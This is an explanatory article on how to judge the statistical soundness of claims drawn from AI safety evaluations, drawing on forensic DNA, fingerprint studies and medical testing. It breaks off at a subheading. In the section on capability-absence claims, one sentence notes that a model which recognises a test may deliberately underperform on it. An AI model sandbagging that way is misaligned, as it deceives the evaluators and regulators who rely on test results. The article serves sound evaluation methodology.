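# Statistical validation of claims made by AI safety evaluations

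## What a safety evaluation claims and what would make the claim sound

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves harmfully or has a dangerous ability. Evaluators send the system prompts, set it tasks, or watch people work with it, and turn what they observe into numbers, such as a rate of harmful responses. Developers publish them when they release a model. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat these numbers as their main empirical evidence. Statistical validation means checking whether such a number supports the claim based on it.

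The field is young. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, described evaluation in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) as "much more an art than a science", partly because trivial changes to a test moved the scores. It cited a study in which prompt formatting alone shifted some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

Suppose an evaluator sends 400 requests for help with fraud to a chatbot and marks 20 of the 400 responses as harmful. People may then make any of these statements:

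- The evaluator marked 20 of 400 responses, or 5 percent, as harmful.
- The chatbot responds harmfully to about 5 percent of requests like these.
- The chatbot is safe enough to release.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sort such statements into descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. A descriptive claim covers only what happened in the test. An inferential claim extends to untested cases, and an evaluative claim adds a judgement, here that the chatbot is safe enough. They illustrate this with an imaginary drug trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40 percent on the standard one. The descriptive claim, that more patients in the trial survived on the new treatment, is beyond dispute. The claim that other patients would also live longer is inferential, and the claim that the treatment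 is "superior" is evaluative, because it depends on side effects and perhaps on cost.

Describing the chatbot test's results requires only honest counting. To support the inference, the evaluator has to say which untested requests the 5 percent is meant to cover and why the 400 tested requests resemble them. The judgement also needs a sensible definition of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly counterexample in which an evaluator defines an undesirable response as one containing the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise, but the resulting rate would be useless as a measure of safety.

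Whether to release a system also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur expresses this as a ratio L, the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Release makes sense only if the odds that the system is unsafe are 1 to L or lower, so a regulator who sets L at 100 needs odds of 1 to 100 or lower. Test results don't determine L, so two people who agree on every number in an evaluation can still disagree about release if they choose different values of L.

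Claims about what a system can do can also go beyond what the test measured. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking what someone claims, what the test measured, and whether the two match. They judge that a high score on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at that level. They think it gives little support to the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning.

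### What the 5 percent is an estimate of

The *estimand* is the quantity a claim is about, and the *estimate* is the number the test produced. Here the estimate is 5 percent, and the estimand might be the share of harmful responses to all the fraud requests users will send next year. Those requests are the *population*, and the 400 prompts are the *sample*.

The term comes from clinical trials. ICH, the international body that issues common guidelines for drug trials, glosses an estimand as "what is to be estimated" and wants trial designers to derive it from the question the trial is supposed to answer. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapted the idea to AI. Their version has four parts, which for the chatbot might look like this:

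| Part of the estimand | Choice for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Scope (the population) | Fraud requests in English from ordinary users |
| Data acquisition and handling | A random draw from user logs, without duplicates |
| Metric | Harmful or not, under a written policy |
| Aggregation | The plain average over responses |

Changing any row changes what the number measures. Binette and Reiter complain that evaluations too often compute a score without stating a target.

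The choice of population alone can greatly change the harm rate. Suppose that one in every 1,000 real requests resembles the 400 prompts, and that the other 999 never lead to harm. Then the same chatbot can correctly be said to have a harm rate of 5 percent over fraud requests and 0.005 percent over all requests. Test scores are ambiguous in a similar way. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions like them.

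An evaluation can measure a different quantity from the one a claim about deployment needs. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2 percent) drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among them. Users receive individual responses, so a claim about deployment needs the rate per response, which readers cannot calculate from the card.

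### How far chance could have moved the number

Another 400 prompts from the same population would probably not have produced exactly 20 harmful responses. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this variation from sample to sample. For a share p among n independent prompts it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/400) ≈ 0.0109,

or about 1.1 percentage points. In a bell-shaped distribution about 95 percent of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so the usual 95 percent *confidence interval* runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate:

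0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.0109 = 0.05 ± 0.021,

which gives 2.9 to 7.1 percent.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95 percent in a confidence interval describes the method. If evaluators repeatedly computed such intervals in valid studies, 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of lying between 2.9 and 7.1. The mistake is common. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain they can be that the interval contains the true value.

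The formula above is valid only if the prompts are independent, and test prompts often are not. If the evaluator wrote 40 fraud scenarios and paraphrased each one ten times, a chatbot that fails on one version will tend to fail on the others. The standard correction, which Kaur applies to safety tests, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 400 prompts carry about as much information as 210 independent ones, a number called the *effective sample size*. The standard error grows to 1.5 percentage points, and the interval widens to roughly 2.1 to 7.9 percent.

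### Mistakes in the marking

All of this takes the 20 marks as correct. Suppose instead that an automated judge, a language model that labels responses, did the marking, and that experts later read all 400 responses and found this:

| | Judge flagged it | Judge did not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Harmless | 8 | 376 | 384 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The 8 harmless responses the judge flagged are *false positives*, and the 4 harmful ones it missed are *false negatives*. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses the judge flagged, 12 of 16, or 75 percent. *Specificity* is the share of harmless responses it did not flag, 376 of 384, or 97.9 percent. The *base rate* is the true share of harmful responses, 16 of 400, or 4 percent.

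So the test measured a harm rate of 5 percent when the true rate was 4 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as the sensitivity times the base rate, plus the false positive rate times the share of harmless responses. With these numbers, that is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.021 × 0.96, or about 0.05. When harm is rare, even a small false positive rate matters, because it applies to nearly all the responses. The experts' labels can be no better than the definition of harm they work from, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies seldom provide one.

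### Error that more data does not remove

Suppose the evaluator now sends 40,000 prompts, a hundred times as many, and keeps the same judge. The standard error falls tenfold, to 0.11 points, and if the judge again flags 5 percent, the interval narrows to between 4.8 and 5.2 percent. The old interval included the true rate of 4 percent but the new one doesn't, so the extra data has made the evaluator confident of a wrong answer.

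*Sampling error* is the gap between estimate and estimand that arises by chance because the evaluator saw only a sample. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size. *Bias* is a systematic gap that remains however often the evaluator repeats the test. It can come from the judge's mistakes, for example, or from a set of prompts that does not resemble the population.

Opinion research has an example of that second problem. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey run through Facebook drew about 250,000 responses a week, but by May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited from a random sample of postal addresses,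 tracked the official figures well, and its intervals contained the official rate in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's April estimate was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. The Facebook survey heavily underrepresented people without a college degree, and its weighting did not adjust for education, but this explains only part of the error.

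They could see the error because official counts existed. An evaluator testing an unreleased chatbot has no such count to check against, and Kaur shows how bad the mismatch could be in principle. Suppose a system does harm only in response to one type of request, which is almost absent from the test but makes up most requests in deployment. The system could pass the test cleanly and do harm nearly all the time in use. This case is hypothetical and extreme, but it shows that no test result, however large the test, puts an upper limit on the harm rate in deployment without a further assumption about how the test prompts relate to real requests.

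### What different claims require

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes statistical validity as the question of whether an estimate from a finite sample reliably reflects the underlying quantity. The information a reader needs to answer it depends on the form of the claim.

For a **rate**, such as the 5 percent, the reader needs the population, the unit of counting, the judge's error rates and the interval. The reader also needs to know whether the claim concerns the average case or the worst case, which Apollo Research wanted evaluators to settle. If all 20 harmful responses came from the only 20 prompts about pension fraud, the 5 percent average would hide a topic on which the chatbot failed every time.

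A **comparison**, such as the claim that a retrained chatbot is safer than the old one, requires that both numbers estimate the same kind of quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues find comparisons of attack success rates (the share of adversarial attempts that a judge counts as successful) that are as mismatched as comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. The judge must also make similar errors on both systems. In one of their examples, two systems have the same true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured rates nevertheless average 60 and 46 percent, because the judge's errors tend to overcount successes on one system and undercount them on the other.

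The test also has to be large enough. *Power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Suppose that retraining halves the chatbot's rate from 5 to 2.5 percent, and that the evaluator sends 400 separate prompts to each version. With a conventional significance test, which wrongly reports a difference 5 percent of the time when there is none, the power is only about 46 percent. Reaching the customary 80 percent would take around 900 prompts per version. Rarer harms are even harder to test for. Kaur puts the power of a 400-prompt test to detect a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent at 18.7 percent. A study this weak will usually find no significant difference even when there is one, and Greenland and colleagues stress that a non-significant result does not show that the effect is absent. Sending the same prompts to both versions helps. *How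 to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends confidence intervals on the differences between paired results, because noise that the two versions share cancels out.

An **upper bound** is the more modest claim that the rate is no higher than some figure. It depends on the number of independent trials and the confidence level. A test far too small for a comparison can still support a useful bound. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is still 0.57 percent at 95 percent confidence.

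To claim the **absence of a capability**, such as that the chatbot cannot write working malware, evaluators have to show that their test would have detected the capability if it were present. They can do this most directly with a positive control, running the same test on a system known to have the capability and counting how often the test detects it. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the detection rate. Even a good control is not conclusive, because a model that recognises a test may underperform on it even if the reference model did not.

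In a **detection** claim, someone concludes that a response is harmful because a monitor flagged it. The base rate of harmful responses matters as much as the quality of the monitor. If the judge from the table above screened 100,000 live responses, 100 of them harmful, with the same error rates as in the test, it would catch 75 of the harmful responses and flag about 2,080 harmless ones. Only 3 or 4 of every 100 alarms would be real, compared with 12 of 20 in the test.

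To support a claim about an **effect on people**, such as that a chatbot helps novices plan a fraud, an evaluation needs a control group that works without the chatbot, and preferably random assignment to the two groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that even a randomized trial can fail, for example if members of the control group use an AI system anyway or the developer updates the model halfway through. Higher scores may also reflect more fluent answers rather than more skill. The guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, and advise treating a single trial's result as evidence about one configuration of model, task and participants.

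## How fields with a fixed reference population validate their claims

DNA identification has a firmer statistical basis than other forensic methods, but its early record was poor. According to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a 2016 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), people hailed DNA evidence as infallible when it reached the courts in the late 1980s. At the time, laboratories had no validated rules for deciding whether two DNA patterns matched, or for calculating how often patterns would match by chance. Scientists began working out these rules after a New York court refused to admit such evidence in 1989.

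### From allele frequencies to a match probability

A forensic DNA test compares DNA at a few loci, places on the genome where people differ. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. Suppose blood from a crime scene and blood from a suspect have the same profile, meaning the same alleles, at three loci. Either the suspect left the blood, or someone else with that profile did. The *random match probability* is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the population of possible sources has that profile.

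Counting the people in a sample who have a rare DNA profile gives only a rough estimate of its frequency. The National Research Council's *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992) gives the example of a profile that appears in none of 100 randomly sampled people. Its frequency could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Laboratories therefore count individual alleles, which are common enough to measure, and multiply their frequencies to estimate the profile's frequency.

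In the committee's worked example the profile has alleles with frequencies 0.1 and 0.2 at the first locus, alleles with frequencies 0.3 and 0.1 at the second, and two copies of an allele with frequency 0.2 at the third. For two different alleles with frequencies p and q, the share of people with that pair is 2pq, because either parent could have supplied either allele. For two copies of one allele it is p². That gives

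- first locus: 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04
- second locus: 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06
- third locus: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

and the product, 0.04 × 0.06 × 0.04 = 0.000096, is about 1 in 10,417.

A random-match probability of 0.000096 means that in a city with a million other possible sources, about 96 people besides the suspect would have the same profile. It is not the probability that the suspect is innocent. The *likelihood ratio* divides the probability of the evidence if the suspect is the source by its probability if a random person is, so here it is 1 divided by 0.000096, or 10,417. The National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996) multiplies the odds from all the other evidence by this ratio to get the odds that the suspect is the source. If nothing else distinguishes the suspect from the other million people, odds of 1 to 1,000,000 become roughly 1 to 96. If other evidence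 already puts the odds at 1 to 2, they become about 5,200 to 1.

### When the population has subgroups

Multiplying allele frequencies is correct only if the alleles are independent. The National Research Council's 1992 committee compared this to estimating the share of Europeans who are blond, blue-eyed and fair-skinned. If 1 in 10 people had each trait, multiplying would give 1 in 1,000 for all three, which is too low because the traits tend to occur together in Nordic people. Alleles can cluster within ethnic groups in the same way. In an extreme hypothetical case, an allele has a frequency of 1 percent in the general population and 20 percent in one subgroup. Using the general frequency, the calculated share of people with two copies is 1 in 10,000, but within the subgroup it is 1 in 25.

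Such assumptions could greatly change the reported frequency. In one Manhattan murder investigation, it ranged from 1 in 500 to 1 in 739 billion, depending on the method of calculation. The 1992 committee proposed a deliberately cautious fix, the *ceiling principle*. Researchers would sample 100 people from each of 15 to 20 populations and, for each allele, use the highest frequency they found or 5 percent, whichever was higher.

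Four years later a second committee had enough data to check the multiplication directly, and judged the ceiling unnecessary. The National Research Council's 1996 report compares the number of pairs of people who matched at two or three loci with the number that independence predicts:

| Group | Two-locus matches beyond the prediction | Three-locus matches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.4 percent | 291, against 321 predicted |
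| Black | 2.1 percent | 39, against 35 predicted |
| Hispanic | 2.6 percent | 25, against 18 predicted |
| American Indian | 18 percent | 66, against 32 predicted |

The two-locus prediction was off by 0.4 percent for white Americans, but three-locus matches among American Indians were twice as common as predicted, which the committee attributed to tribal structure. Only data from each group could show that the assumption held well for the first group and failed for the second.

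For cases where the suspect and the true source probably belong to the same subgroup, the committee recommended a correction by the geneticists Balding and Nichols. It uses a number θ (theta) that measures how strongly the population divides into subgroups. For two different alleles, 2pq becomes

2[θ + (1 − θ)p][θ + (1 − θ)q] / [(1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)],

and for two copies of one allele, p² becomes

[2θ + (1 − θ)p][3θ + (1 − θ)p] / [(1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)].

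With θ = 0, these are the old formulas. The committee considered 0.01 a cautious value for US cities and suggested 0.03 for isolated villages. In the three-locus example, the answer is 1 in 10,417 with θ = 0, about 1 in 7,200 with θ = 0.01 and about 1 in 3,900 with θ = 0.03. For a real four-locus profile in the white database, the corresponding figures are 1 in 379 million, 1 in 120 million and 1 in 20 million.

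Balding and Nichols wanted to apply the correction even without direct evidence of a shared subgroup. The committee called that "unnecessarily conservative", because the true source's subgroup is usually unknown. They disagreed about the reference population, meaning the people who might have left the blood, whose ancestry may differ from the suspect's. The committee noted that experts also disagree about whether this population should include everyone or only young men, and whether it should be local or national.

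The databases are not random samples either. Much of the data comes from blood banks, paternity tests and criminal records. This would be a concern in an opinion poll, but it did not worry the committee because the loci have no known function. A person's alleles there are unrelated to whether the person gives blood or is involved in a paternity case, and different databases give similar answers. Overall, the committee believed its estimates were right to within a factor of ten in either direction.

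### Laboratory error

All these calculations assume that the laboratory read the profiles correctly. A technician who swaps two tubes can produce a false match however rare the profile is. The National Research Council's 1992 committee gave the hypothetical example of a laboratory that reports a chance match probability of 1 in 1,000,000 but has made one error in 500 tests, and wanted the jury to hear both figures. If that error was a false match and the rate still applies, a laboratory mistake is about 2,000 times as likely as coincidence to implicate an innocent person. Testing more loci until the match probability reached 1 in a billion would hardly change the overall risk of a false match.

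The 1992 committee wanted laboratories to keep measuring their error rates in blind tests, where analysts don't know that a sample is a test. The 1996 committee was more sceptical of the resulting rates. *Ensuring High Standards of Laboratory Performance*, a chapter of its National Academies report, points out that even 1,000 tests without an error leave an upper bound of 0.30 percent on the error rate, and one error raises that bound only to 0.47 percent. A jury might prefer a laboratory with no errors to a laboratory with one, although both could have a true error rate of 0.10 percent.

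Error rates also change when laboratories fix their mistakes. Cellmark, a commercial laboratory, made two false matches in 125 test samples in 1988 and 1989, found the causes and changed its procedures. It then made no errors in 450 tests. The committee thought it wrong to pool the results into an error rate of 2 in 575. But the clean run alone is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the error rate had stayed the same, two errors in 575 tests would both fall in the first 125 about 5 percent of the time, and 450 clean tests are compatible with a rate of up to 0.66 percent. Much of the case for improvement therefore depends on knowing what caused the errors and how the laboratory fixed them.

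The 1996 committee's preferred safeguard was to split the sample and have another laboratory repeat the test. A retest helps the jury decide whether this particular match is wrong, but it cannot catch a mix-up that happened before the sample was split.

### Black-box studies of examiners

Researchers can check DNA analysis one step at a time. Fingerprint comparison is harder to check this way, because the examiner judges which ridge details to use and how much similarity is enough for a match. For such methods, PCAST insisted on *black-box studies*, in which researchers give many examiners many pairs of prints. The researchers know which pairs come from the same finger, and they count the wrong answers without trying to follow the examiners' reasoning.

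Fingerprint validation studies need to count both false positives (declared matches between prints from different people) and false negatives (exclusions of prints from the same finger). An examiner who never declared a match would have no false positives but would be useless, so PCAST wanted experts to report both the false positive rate and the sensitivity.

The design of the test problems matters as much as their number. In a *closed-set* study, the true source is always among the options, so an examiner can do well by picking whichever option looks closest. In real cases, the true source may be absent. A 2010 bitemark study included bites by a person whose dental model the examiners did not have. Certified examiners wrongly matched those bites to one of the three candidates 17 percent of the time. In firearms research, where examiners compare the marks that guns leave on ammunition, closed-set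 studies underestimated the false positive rate by more than 100-fold, according to the addendum to the original report (PCAST 2017).

By 2016 PCAST had found only three studies of fingerprints or firearms that it considered properly designed for the purpose. Their false positive rates were:

| Study | Estimate | Upper 95 percent bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI Laboratory | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
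| Fingerprints, another crime laboratory | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper bound because it most wanted to avoid underestimating the rate. The gap between the two columns reflects how much data each row is based on. About 6 errors in 3,600 comparisons would produce both FBI figures, so two more errors would have raised the estimate from about 1 in 600 to about 1 in 450.

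The second fingerprint study's error rate is 25 times the first's and lies well outside the first study's bound, a far larger difference than either interval would suggest. Neither interval allows for differences between laboratories, sets of prints or groups of examiners, and PCAST thought that problems with the studies might also explain part of the gap. Anyone quoting a single "fingerprint error rate" would therefore need to identify the examiners it describes.

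PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison was *foundationally valid*, meaning that studies had shown it could work and how often it failed. Firearms comparison fell short because it had only one suitable study, which no journal had published. PCAST also required *validity as applied*, meaning that the examiner used the method properly in the case at hand, which a low error rate in studies does not guarantee. After the Madrid train bombing of 2004, an FBI examiner wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon, with "100 percent certainty". The examiner had reinterpreted five of the seven original points of comparison to fit Mayfield's print.

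### Volunteers, missing answers and "inconclusive"

Critics have since pointed out that the examiners in black-box studies are usually volunteers who know they are taking a test. If careful examiners are more likely to sign up, the study measures an unusually good group.

Some participants also leave problems unanswered. Suppose researchers hand out 1,000 pairs of prints, each from two different people, and receive 600 answers with 6 false positives, a rate of 1 percent. That is a fair estimate if participants skipped pairs at random. But if they skipped the difficult pairs and would have got 5 percent of those wrong, the rate over all 1,000 pairs would be 2.6 percent.

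The hardest dispute is over how to count "inconclusive", which examiners may answer when they cannot decide. If examiners compare another 1,000 pairs from different people and report 10 false matches, 340 inconclusive answers and 650 correct exclusions, the false positive rate is 1.0 percent of all answers and 1.5 percent of the conclusive ones. Counting every inconclusive answer as an error gives an error rate of 35 percent.

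PCAST preferred to leave inconclusive answers out of the error rate, because fingerprint evidence used against a defendant normally comes from a conclusive examination. This is reasonable, but it assumes that examiners answer "inconclusive" about as readily in a test as in their ordinary work. That answer carries no penalty in a test, so examiners may give it for the pairs they would otherwise have got wrong. Counting inconclusive answers as errors, however, is unfair when a print is too smudged for anyone to judge. The most useful report would give the numbers of correct, wrong and inconclusive answers, so that readers could calculate whichever rate they needed.

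### The dispute over PCAST

On the day PCAST released its report, the US Department of Justice objected that the report had overlooked many published studies that seemed to meet its criteria. The department said the omission "discredits the PCAST report as a thorough evaluation of scientific validity". PCAST then asked for the missing studies. It received responses from 26 parties and considered the more than 400 papers they cited, most of which it had already reviewed. In late December the department told PCAST that it had no additional studies.

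Other respondents questioned whether black-box studies were necessary, citing examiners' experience, accreditation and training, and research on how much fingerprints or hairs vary between people. PCAST replied that none of these measures how often examiners reach the wrong answer. One expert subcommittee conceded that nobody knew the error rate of microscopic hair comparison but denied that this made the discipline less scientific. PCAST considered the missing error rate the central issue.

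The Justice Department had called hair comparison valid and reliable in a draft document, citing among other evidence a 2002 FBI study. In that study, examiners had found 80 pairs of hairs indistinguishable, but DNA tests showed that in 9 of those pairs, or 11 percent, the hairs came from different people. PCAST called this a stunningly high error rate, and the result does count against the method. But the 11 percent is the share of declared matches that were wrong, which depends on how many of the suspects were the true source, so the false positive rate can't be calculated from it.

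A subcommittee of fingerprint specialists raised a more constructive objection. They feared that demand for black-box studies would use up the money for research into how examiners decide, which might eventually lead to an objective method that replaces personal judgement. PCAST agreed that further black-box studies had less value for a discipline that had already measured its accuracy, but not for disciplines that had never done so.

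Prosecutors objected too, with the National District Attorneys Association (2016) writing to President Obama that it had "substantial concern" about the report's logic. In a legal treatise quoted on the blog Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law (2016), Faigman and colleagues complain that courts have largely ignored mainstream scientists' view that much routine forensic evidence is unsound.

### What a pooled error rate throws away

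Many forensic statisticians prefer likelihood ratios to error rates for another reason. A pooled error rate treats every declared match alike, although a match on a sharp, complete print is much stronger evidence than one on a smudge. An invented study of 1,000 same-source pairs and 1,000 different-source pairs, half of them clear and half smudged, shows how much this can matter:

| Prints | Same-source pairs matched | Different-source pairs matched | Likelihood ratio of a match |
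|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 490 of 500 | 1 of 500 | 490 |
| Smudged | 300 of 500 | 9 of 500 | 33 |
| All | 790 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 79 |

The likelihood ratio here is the share of same-source pairs that examiners matched divided by the share of different-source pairs that they matched. A jury that heard only the pooled ratio of 79 would give a smudged print more than twice the weight it deserves and a clear print less than a sixth of what it deserves.

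The finer figures are also less certain. The ratio of 490 depends on a single false match, and the data are also compatible with a false match rate of nearly 1 percent, which would cut the ratio to about 100. One could also divide the prints by size, pressure and number of ridge details, until every group had too few pairs to measure anything. DNA analysts avoid this problem by calculating a likelihood ratio from allele frequencies. Fingerprint examiners have no comparably simple model, which is partly why PCAST wanted large databases of prints and automated methods.

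Likelihood ratios therefore still need to be tested in studies with known answers. A ratio of 33 for a smudged print is an empirical claim, and testing it means checking whether matches with that score are 33 times as common among same-source pairs as among different-source pairs. A good study would report results by print quality and give the uncertainty for each group.

### Patients, healthy people and test scores

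Medicine has long dealt with error rates that differ between groups. A blood test might detect 95 percent of advanced tumours and 50 percent of early ones. Its sensitivity would then be 90.5 percent in a study where 90 percent of the cancer patients have advanced disease, but 59 percent in a screening programme where only 20 percent do. Specificity can vary too. A test may rarely give false alarms among healthy students but often give them among patients with another disease that produces the same symptoms.

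This *spectrum effect* changes a test's sensitivity and specificity, which a change in the base rate alone does not. In a sound study, researchers therefore recruit the patients for whom doctors would order the test, preferably everyone who arrives at a clinic over some period. They then use a separate and better method, such as a biopsy, to establish who has the disease. If doctors perform biopsies only on patients who tested positive, they never discover the cases that the test missed.

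Laboratories also judge whether a result is normal by comparing it with a *reference interval*, usually the range that contains the middle 95 percent of results from a defined group of healthy people, customarily at least 120. By construction, 1 healthy person in 20 falls outside this range, so it does not mark a boundary between health and disease. A healthy person who takes 20 independent tests has a 64 percent chance of at least one "abnormal" result.

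A laboratory that adopts a reference interval from elsewhere can check it on a small local sample. A common rule accepts the interval if no more than 2 of 20 healthy local people fall outside it. If the intended 5 percent of healthy local people fall outside the interval, it passes 92 percent of the time. If 15 percent do, it still passes about 40 percent of the time, so the check reliably catches only large mismatches.

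A score on a psychological test may have no meaning apart from the reference population. Publishers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, using a sample chosen to resemble a country's population at a given date. The sample's results are the test's *norms*. In many countries raw scores rose during the twentieth century by the equivalent of about 3 IQ points a decade, so norms went out of date even when the questions did not. Suppose a population has gained 6 points since the publisher set the norms. About 2.3 percent of people should score below 70, a traditional threshold for intellectual disability, but on the old norms only about 0.8 percent would. Nearly two-thirds of the people the threshold should identify would score above it.

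### The procedure these fields share

Despite their differences, these fields go about validation in much the same way:

| Step | DNA identification | Fingerprint comparison | Diagnostic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the population | People who could have left the sample | Prints of the quality found in casework, and working examiners | Patients for whom doctors would order the test |
| Sample it | At least several hundred people per group | Many examiners and many pairs | Everyone eligible at several clinics |
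| Establish the truth independently | Test samples from known donors | Pairs from known fingers | A biopsy or later follow-up |
| Report errors with bounds | Match probability, with laboratory error separate | False positives, false negatives and inconclusive answers | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Revalidate after a change | New loci or equipment | New kinds of prints | A new version or a new mix of patients |

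Some changes do not require a new validation. *Informational Scientific Primers for Officers of the Court* (Jones, Farrell and Benson, 2025) distinguishes validation, which establishes by experiment that a method is fit for its purpose, from verification, which checks that a validated method performs as expected when others use it. The 20-person check of a reference interval is a verification. It makes sense only because someone else has done the larger study and the method has not changed.

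A study also doesn't support claims about cases unlike the ones in it. According to PCAST, researchers have established a method's reliability only within the range of problems they tested. For example, a DNA method that works on blood from one person may fail on a mixture in which the suspect contributed only 1 percent of the DNA.

### The five populations in an AI evaluation

Even the human populations in these examples are only approximately fixed, meaning that they change slowly compared with the time researchers need to sample them and use the results. Allele frequencies change as people migrate and marry into other groups, but this takes generations. The National Research Council's 1996 report gives the example of a population formed by mixing Swiss and Spanish people in equal numbers. In the first generation, one pair of alleles occurs together about 4 percent more often than multiplying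 their frequencies predicts, and by the third the excess is only about 1 percent. Psychological norms become outdated over decades, but the mix of patients at a clinic can change as soon as doctors begin to order a test for milder symptoms.

An AI evaluation can involve five populations: models, tasks, requests, people and attackers. They differ a great deal in how well this condition holds.

A particular model can be kept more constant than any human population. If the developer keeps the same weights, settings, instructions and surrounding software, an evaluator can test the identical system thousands of times. Once the developer changes any of these, the new version is more like a new forensic method than the same method in another laboratory, so a brief verification may not be enough. Claims about language models in general are even harder to validate, because there are few leading models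 and many share training data and techniques. Ten of them may therefore provide much less information than ten independent draws from a population.

Evaluators can also agree on a fixed set of *tasks*, as test publishers fix a set of questions, so that they can compare models on equal terms. They still do not know what wider population the tasks represent. Nobody has a list of all programming tasks or all scientific questions from which to draw a random sample, whereas a geneticist knows at least roughly who lives in a country. A published set of tasks can also lose its value if the answers enter a model's training data.

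An evaluator with access to user logs can define the population of *requests* as everything users asked in a given month and sample from it at random. The resulting rate holds for that month but may not hold later, because requests change as users discover new uses, the product reaches new countries, and better models attract harder questions. A new system has no user logs before release, so evaluators have to use an older system's logs or write their own prompts.

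DNA analysts can rely on convenience samples such as blood donors because the way a person enters the database is unrelated to the person's alleles. Evaluators who write prompts lose this advantage because they often choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, so selection is closely related to the result. Such prompts can be excellent for finding failures and still give a poor estimate of how often failures occur in use.

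*People* take part in evaluations as users, as participants in experiments and as experts who label responses. Evaluators can sample them with the ordinary methods of medicine and psychology. Characteristics such as age change slowly, but skill with AI systems can change within months. If a trial measures how much a chatbot helps novices, the kind of novice it studied may soon be rare, and people who have never used such a system become harder to recruit for a control group.

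*Attackers* fit the procedure worst because they adapt. Someone trying to get harmful help from a chatbot can study its defences, try hundreds of wordings and share whichever works, whereas a person cannot choose alleles to match a stranger's DNA profile and a tumour cannot study a blood test to evade it. Blocking known attacks changes which attacks people try next, so a random sample of past attempts may be a poor guide to future ones. Evaluators can still fix an attack protocol by convention, for example 50 testers with ten hours each and a stated set of tools. The success rate allows a fair comparison between two systems under that protocol, but it does not cover attackers with more time or a new technique.

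## Scores on fixed test sets

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to every model they want to compare. Suppose a model answers 100 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly. The uncertainty in its 50 percent score depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the model's performance on exactly these 200 questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all the questions that could have gone into the benchmark.

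Imagine that the model always answers the same 100 questions correctly and always gets the other 100 wrong. Every run produces a score of 50 percent, so its benchmark accuracy is 50 percent with no run-to-run error. But the benchmark's writers could have written 200 other questions. If the model can answer half of all such questions, its score on a fresh set of 200 would vary with a standard error of

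√(0.5 × 0.5/200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for its generalized accuracy therefore runs from 43 to 57 percent.

A model that guesses, with a 50 percent chance of being right on every question, has the same standard error of 3.5 points on a single run, but all of it comes from chance variation in its answers. Averaging 100 runs would cut it to 0.35 points. For the model that always gives the same answers, 100 runs would not reduce the uncertainty about generalized accuracy.

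A developer can use benchmark accuracy to check whether an update broke anything, because both versions answer the same questions. A claim that a model refuses requests for help with weapons covers more than the prompts in the test, so it should be tested with generalized accuracy. The choice of measure can change the conclusion, since NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

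### What repeated runs can reduce

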